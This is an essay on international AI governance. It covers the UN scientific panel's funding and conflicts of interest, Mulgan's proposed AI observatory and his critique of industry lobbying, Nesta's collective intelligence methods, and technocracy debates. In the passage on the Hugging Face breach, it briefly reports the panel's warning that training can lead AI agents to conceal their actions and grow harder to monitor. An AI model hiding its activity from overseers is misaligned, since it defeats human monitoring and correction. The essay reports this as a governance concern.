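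The Hugging Face breach was an early test of Chatham House's theory about crises. It led to a prompt scientific brief and much diplomacy, but by December 2026 it had not produced a binding international agreement. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), published at the end of September, found no consensus among governments and companies on the risks, the necessary safeguards or who should set them. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thought Britain could use its G20 presidency to promote global guardrails, but only with the support of the United States and China. The breach may have been too small to be the kind of crisis Chatham House had in mind.

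### Money and independence

The UN gave the panel a global job without a proper budget. The General Assembly asked Guterres to support it "within existing resources", and at his press conference a South African journalist pointed out that there were none. Guterres replied that there would be many ways to find funding. The preliminary report lists the donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money comes from the technology sector.

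Tucker and colleagues object that the panel did not disclose the amounts or conditions of its funding or publish declarations of its members' interests. They do not allege that anyone has captured it. Their proposed remedies include itemised declarations, a standing committee on conflicts of interest and pooled funding, so that no donor can be linked to a particular piece of work. They do not oppose the idea of a panel, since Dignum sat on the advisory body that recommended it.

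Oweke raises a similar doubt about the membership. Governments broadly agreed that the panel should be independent of big technology companies, yet four of its 40 members work mainly for such companies in the United States. Governments were also unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy aims, but Tucker and colleagues say the secretariat is based there anyway.

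Sharper criticism came in September, when Nafeez Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing. According to Ahmed, the UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest. Such ties do not show that a donor changed a finding, and the panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach reflected poorly on OpenAI. It referred to neglected basic cybersecurity and to training methods that can lead agents to conceal their actions. But without full declarations of interests, readers have no good way to tell whether a judgement is sound or merely suits the donors.

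Mulgan's proposal has some of the same weaknesses, although none of these critics is writing about him. He and his co-authors did not discuss who would pay for the observatory, and a shortage of public money led the panel to turn to outside donors. They did call for "maximum transparency" about conflicts of interest, a standard the panel has not met.

They also hoped that focusing on facts would make the observatory legitimate, but facts have proved contentious too. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) criticizes the panel for defining AI without mentioning the people who develop and train it, an omission he expects to carry over into policy. An observatory would also have needed a definition of AI, at least to decide what belonged in its registry.

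### Mulgan blames the industry

Mulgan and colleagues conceded in 2023 that winning legitimacy for a new body "will not be easy". It would have to persuade the United States, China and other powers that it filled a gap, and large companies that they could not control the agenda for long. By August 2026 Mulgan was putting much more of the blame on the companies. In his essay *The AI distraction machine*, he accused the industry of using seven strategies to avoid regulation. The last, and perhaps most important, is to block any institution that could challenge the industry.

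Mulgan offers some evidence, writing that about 3,500 lobbyists work on AI in Washington and that the industry's federal lobbying budget was more than $40 million for the first half of 2026. These figures show how hard companies try to influence policy, but not that they prevented a particular institution from being created. The disputes over the UN Scientific Panel were largely between governments. Mulgan also writes that the EU still has only one institution to regulate AI, a Spanish agency, but this claim leaves out the European Commission's AI Office.

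Some company leaders have since asked for more oversight. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis backed the idea but did not help work out the details. Mulgan could call this a "feint", his term for supporting regulation in public while lobbying against it in private. He may be right, but his theory would then explain both opposition to regulation and support for it, so it needs evidence of what companies do when a specific law is being considered.

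The essay also creates a problem for the observatory, because Mulgan writes that Silicon Valley now favours "committees, conferences, summits, and high-level expert panels", and an observatory without powers looks much like an expert panel. He can answer that he always meant it as a first step, and that the industry prefers panels as a substitute for stronger bodies. But that answer depends on the registry, the incident database and the access to models, which would make an observatory inconvenient for companies, and the UN left out all three.

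Mulgan's description fits the UN Scientific Panel less well than it fits the AI for Good Global Commission, which the ITU was also convening in July 2026. Marc Benioff of Salesforce co-chaired the commission, and its members included Amazon's chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, as Common Dreams reported, so the description fits it well. The UN panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, complained, much as Mulgan might, that "concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests" were largely dictating AI's direction, according to the ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*.

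Mulgan's treatment of catastrophic risk is harder to defend. He argues that companies talk about human extinction to divert attention from present problems such as facial recognition and copyright. He calls the testing done by Britain's AI Security Institute "important work", but lists the institute among the distractions and says such initiatives have had little practical effect. In *The AI distraction playbook* (2026), a longer version of the essay, he adds that this testing covers a tiny fraction of his thousand-cell matrix.

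The Hugging Face breach suggests that the fraction matters. When it announced its brief on the incident, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that people may not be able to reliably control agents as they become harder to monitor and better at hiding their activity. It also warned that a local failure could spread across organisations and borders. This matters for governance now, because an inspector cannot learn much by watching a system that hides what it does.

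Mulgan's complaint about priorities has some support. Tucker and colleagues say that the UN Scientific Panel emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk and covered the harms of existing systems in much less depth, without explaining how it chose. Mulgan is also right that testing AI systems restrains nobody unless a public body can act on the results. But this is a reason to give the AI Security Institute more power, not to treat its subject as a distraction. The 2023 proposal itself warned of "out-of-control AI" and called for logging incidents in which AI helped to create dangerous pathogens. The observatory's incident database would also have had to include the Hugging Face breach.

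## Collective intelligence, institutional design and the charge of technocracy

Mulgan expected collective intelligence methods to bring citizens into the work of the Global AI Observatory. British councils and a UN agency have used such methods, mostly on subjects other than AI. Critics of Nesta, the foundation where he promoted them, argue that the methods make political choices look technical. Nobody seems to have published that criticism of his AI proposals, but part of it applies to them.

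### How collective intelligence design works

In an article for the Finnish innovation fund Sitra, Mulgan complained that the world had invested hugely in artificial intelligence and much less in collective intelligence. He wrote that even when people organise meetings, they ignore almost everything known about making them effective.

Nesta's *Principles* sets out a five-stage procedure for applying the idea. Designers first choose whether their purpose is to understand a problem, seek solutions, make a decision or learn from experience. Nesta advises them to recruit people who think differently from one another and to let each person contribute independently, so that the loudest does not sway the group.

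*The Strategy Room* (Berditchevskaia, Edgar and colleagues, 2023) describes a project that used the method to find out which climate policies residents would support in their own area.

| Stage | What happened in the Strategy Room pilot |
|---|---|
| Define the challenge | Councils wanted to know residents' priorities for reaching net zero emissions |
| Gather information | The designers chose eight policies on travel, heating and food that could cut emissions substantially and on which there was little evidence of public opinion |
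| Mobilise people | Twelve councils brought 638 people to 66 sessions between January and March 2023 |
| Connect and interpret | Small groups rated each policy, discussed it and rated it again |
| Create change | Councils received the results and decided what to do with them |

At each session, up to twelve residents sat around a table, each with an iPad. One policy was to pedestrianise the town centre and charge petrol and diesel cars to drive into it. The residents watched an animation, then an actor playing someone from the future who had lived with the policy. They each rated the policy out of ten. The screen showed how opinions in the group varied, a facilitator guided a short discussion, and everyone rated the policy again.

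Nesta had participants rate each policy before and after the discussion, and support rose slightly for three of the eight policies. Participants were also more positive than respondents to a YouGov poll, but that is weaker evidence for the method, because people willing to spend two hours discussing climate policy may have been more supportive to begin with.

A later round added 395 people and brought the total to 19 local authorities, according to Nesta's *The Strategy Room rollout*. In the pilot, more than 80% of participants had backed every policy. Support was considerably lower in the later round, although more than half of participants in each council still backed the policies. Nesta suggests that some people doubted their council could deliver. The two rounds mostly involved different places, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind.

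Nesta has since used similar methods on AI. In 2025, it ran 36 workshops in which 281 members of the public and users of social care assessed two AI tools for public services. One of them, Magic Notes, reduces paperwork for social workers. The other, Consult, comes from a team inside the British government and finds themes in responses to public consultations, as Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* explains. Each pilot produced a purely advisory label that summarised public confidence in the tool.

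### Collaboration and influence

Nesta set up its Centre for Collective Intelligence Design in about 2018, while Mulgan was chief executive. The centre soon began a two-year partnership with the UN Development Programme (UNDP), which was building a network of Accelerator Labs to find local solutions to development problems. Nesta says about 370 UNDP staff from 72 countries helped test *The Collective Intelligence Design Playbook* (2019), the centre's manual with more than 30 activities and 69 prompt cards. UNDP hosts the playbook on its website, and the OECD lists it among its resources for public innovation.

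This collaboration was large, but it is weaker evidence of influence because UNDP's staff were helping Nesta develop the playbook rather than choosing a finished method on its merits. UNDP (2021) put the network's reach at 115 countries, but a country with access to a lab did not necessarily use Nesta's methods. The partnership also concerned the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, not AI. Mulgan deserves some credit for the centre, but Kathy Peach, Aleks Berditchevskaia and Theo Bass wrote the playbook.

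The Collective Intelligence Project works more directly on AI. Its founders, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, co-wrote the observatory proposal with Mulgan, and in 2023 the project worked with Anthropic on an experiment in which about 1,000 Americans helped to draft principles for a chatbot. The co-authorship does not show that Mulgan shaped the project, and its founders may have influenced him. The field also did not begin with him. Thomas Malone, another co-author of the proposal, had co-edited a handbook of collective intelligence in 2015, two years before *Big Mind*.

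### The Institutional Architecture Lab

Mulgan co-founded the Institutional Architecture Lab to fill what he saw as a gap in expertise. In his May 2024 paper on British institutions, he argued that no centre anywhere specialised in designing public bodies, so governments set up committees or hired consultancies, which often recycled old models.

The lab publishes a playbook with six principles for designing, testing and changing institutions. *The Institutional Architecture Lab*, a page in the Australian policy library APO, also lists the lab's papers on government strategy teams and on public procurement in the age of AI.

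Mulgan sketched some alternatives to the usual hierarchy in *Design, Policy and Government*, a set of slides that a British government blog published in December 2025. He recommended "protocol-based" institutions for energy. These set rules for how independent organisations connect and share data, much as the internet does. He thought a loose network of small groups that support one another, like the threads of a fungus, would suit care. He did not apply either model to AI in the slides, but the protocol model might fit. A small central body could require hospitals, banks and police forces to log AI failures in the same format, and leave each sector's inspectors to act on them.

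It is hard to establish who has used the lab's work. In January 2024 Mulgan told the Carnegie Council that some foundations and the United Nations were involved. In their September 2026 article for Philea, an association of European foundations, he and Juha Leppänen wrote that the lab's work with governments and foundations extends to new national institutions to regulate AI, without naming a client or a regulator. The slides on the government blog show that officials gave Mulgan a platform, but the evidence that the lab has influenced AI regulation is still only self-reported.

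The lab also has competition, so a government that creates an AI regulator will have many designs to borrow from. *Foundations for the future* (Stix, 2021) sketched a blueprint for AI governance institutions three years before the lab began work. Lenhart's *Designing a New Digital Regulator* documents more than 20 works that propose or analyse a new American agency for AI and technology.

### What critics mean by technocracy

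People who call an arrangement technocratic may mean that experts are making decisions that should be left to politics, that public participation collects opinions without sharing power, or that treating governance as a design problem hides conflicts of interest.

Most reviewers of Mulgan's books have made none of these claims. In Issues in Science and Technology's *The Science-Politics Power Struggle*, Helen Pearson, who also teaches at University College London, found it sensible that governments rather than researchers should govern science. Civil Service World's *Book review* recommended *Big Mind* to a government whose leaders too often do not hear from the front line.

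Watts came closest to the charge of technocracy in *Big Mind. How Collective Intelligence Can Change Our World*, a review for a journal of social simulation. He wanted Mulgan to say more about "political, technocratic and intellectual elites (including think tanks!)" and asked why people did not solve more problems locally. He also wanted less about data and more about how policies come into force. But he was criticising omissions and did not accuse Mulgan of favouring rule by experts.

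The fullest academic criticism concerns Nesta. Williamson (2014), in *Knowing public services*, analysed 26 texts from Nesta, the Innovation Unit and Demos, a think tank that Mulgan co-founded. He found that the texts described citizens both as partners in producing public services and as sources of data for algorithms. Williamson drew on Andrew Barry's argument that this interactive style of politics is expected to "minimise the possibilities for unexpected political controversies and conflicts". Barry had cited an article by Mulgan as evidence that the style was popular.

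A year later, Williamson (2015) argued in *Governing methods* that policy labs such as Nesta's present their methods as neutral and play down the values behind them. One of his examples was an index, proposed in a Nesta report, for rating digital products for schools. The index's measure of good teaching favoured enquiry and problem-solving, so it reflected one side of an old argument about how children should learn while looking like an objective score.

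Williamson mentioned Mulgan, but he was writing about schools and public services before Mulgan made his first AI proposal. He also studied what these organisations published rather than what happened when people used their methods. According to Research Professional News' *Innovation at the crossroads* (2019), Nesta under Mulgan was itself asking who benefits from innovation policy and whether the policy needed to be more democratic.

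Mulgan's successor at Nesta, Ravi Gurumurthy, later gave Williamson's argument some support. In Cast from Clay's *Lessons from an innovation agency chief executive*, he said Nesta tries to avoid targets that opponents can turn into political weapons, and may choose one that is "a little bit more technocratic" instead. This may be good tactics, but it is also what Williamson meant by playing down politics.

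*Public policymaking*, MacQuillan's essay for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, criticises the use of AI to make policy. The criticism does not mention Mulgan and is not about institutions for governing AI. MacQuillan calls this use of AI technocratic and warns that it can simulate consultation, for instance by interpreting vast numbers of public submissions, which is close to what Consult does. But MacQuillan's remedies include people's councils and popular assemblies, and Mulgan also wants more participation, so they disagree mainly about whether AI should have a part in it.

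### Mulgan's replies

Mulgan does not seem to have answered any of these critics by name, but some of his general positions work as replies. He told the Carnegie Council that British ministers had hidden behind the phrase "follow the science" during the pandemic. Ministers could learn from science that infections might grow exponentially, but not how to weigh the young against the old or health against the economy. Scientists ended up making decisions without suitable training or clear accountability. Mulgan would like bodies with "ethics" in their titles to add "politics", because many of the questions they handle are collective choices.

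Someone who wanted experts to rule would not hold these views. Mulgan also criticises politicians, who can become president or prime minister without an hour of training, and he thinks every country needs an academy for them. Training in science could help ministers challenge their advisers, but it would not settle disagreements about values, and whoever wrote the curriculum would have some influence over how ministers understood the problems.

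Mulgan's view of regulators is more open to the charge of technocracy. He told the Carnegie Council that the EU's AI Act would need powerful regulators with set outcomes to achieve and considerable freedom to choose the rules, because legislators cannot predict the technology. If a parliament told such a regulator to make hiring software fair, the regulator would have to decide whether that means selecting men and women at equal rates or predicting their performance with equal accuracy, and software often cannot do both. That choice is political, though it looks technical. Mulgan could point to Britain's fertilisation authority, which was created after a long parliamentary debate and has to explain its reasoning. An AI regulator with this much freedom would need both safeguards.

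### Who would decide in the observatory

Mulgan and colleagues expected scientists to do most of the observatory's work. The proposal formally leaves no political decisions to experts, since governments would still decide policy.

In practice, facts are hard to separate from prescriptions. To choose systems for the registry, for example, someone would have to judge whether software that wrongly rejects job applicants matters more than software that gives bad medical advice. Mulgan also told the Carnegie Council that only a handful of the world's 200 or so governments have any deep capacity in AI, and that the rest need someone to provide draft laws. If a ministry has no specialists, a model law written by experts could settle most questions before parliament sees a bill.

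The criticism about participation is the most damaging. Only the observatory's member organisations would nominate its contributors. Citizens could send in what they knew, but the proposal gave them no right to set priorities or receive an answer. The observatory would mainly have used crowdsourcing. Nesta's Peter Baeck said at Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy that crowdsourcing suits understanding a problem, while deliberation works better for making decisions.

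The Strategy Room has a similar weakness, despite Nesta's principle of "data empowerment, not data extraction". Residents rated policies that the designers had chosen, and the councils decided what to do next. In Suffolk, the organisers used the findings to plan social media campaigns and events to correct common misconceptions, especially about electric vehicles. Some residents may well have been misinformed, but the council used their views to change their minds rather than its own policy. The observatory could have shared some power by giving a citizens' assembly the right to propose systems for the registry and receive a written reply.

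The claim that design hides conflicts of interest fits Mulgan less well, since by August 2026 he was openly accusing the industry of blocking new institutions. He was more hopeful in 2024, when he told the Carnegie Council that the linking institutions he favoured were "not necessarily so hard to create" because they might not directly challenge established power. That may be true of a body that sets technical standards, but a registry that exposed companies' systems to outside scrutiny would challenge that power directly.

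### Who should pay for institutional design

In their September 2026 article, Mulgan and Leppänen wrote that civil society and philanthropy had "gone silent" about the crisis in public institutions. They suggested that foundations feared that moving beyond projects and programmes would not be legitimate, and that some lacked confidence with technology. They thought that political parties were poorly suited to designing institutions and that businesses would put their own interests first.

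Calling philanthropy "silent" is an exaggeration. The Gulbenkian Foundation paid for the Strategy Room's second round, the MacArthur Foundation funded research with Nesta and others on new ways of governing, and foundations have backed Mulgan's own lab from the beginning. But the first two grants paid for a project and a research programme, so they fit the narrower complaint that philanthropy seldom goes on to build institutions. Mulgan and Leppänen also have an interest here, since their lab already works with foundations and could benefit if foundations spent more.

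Private money can protect an institution from changes of government. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, from the Technology Policy Institute, an American think tank, notes that the US AI Safety Institute lasted less than two years before the government dismantled and repurposed it. But donors have their own interests. Mulgan told the Carnegie Council that politicians often do not dare to raise serious taxation of billionaires, because billionaires fund politics. An institutional designer hoping for another grant from a technology fortune might be just as reluctant to propose strict controls on technology companies.

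The Technology Policy Institute (2026) recommends an irrevocable endowment for a research centre on AI governance, so that the donor loses control after giving the money. Nesta began similarly, with £80 million from the National Lottery. An endowment makes researchers independent of their funder, but also of voters. That is acceptable for a centre that only publishes advice, but not for a regulator that can refuse a licence. How to fund a proposed American body to test AI systems was still undecided, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

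Private funding is therefore easier to justify for designing institutions than for running them. Foundations could pay for several competing designs and publish the terms of each grant. A parliament could then choose a design and fund the institution from taxes. If the parliament receives only one design, private funding makes accountability worse, because the donor and the designer may already have decided whom the institution will answer to.
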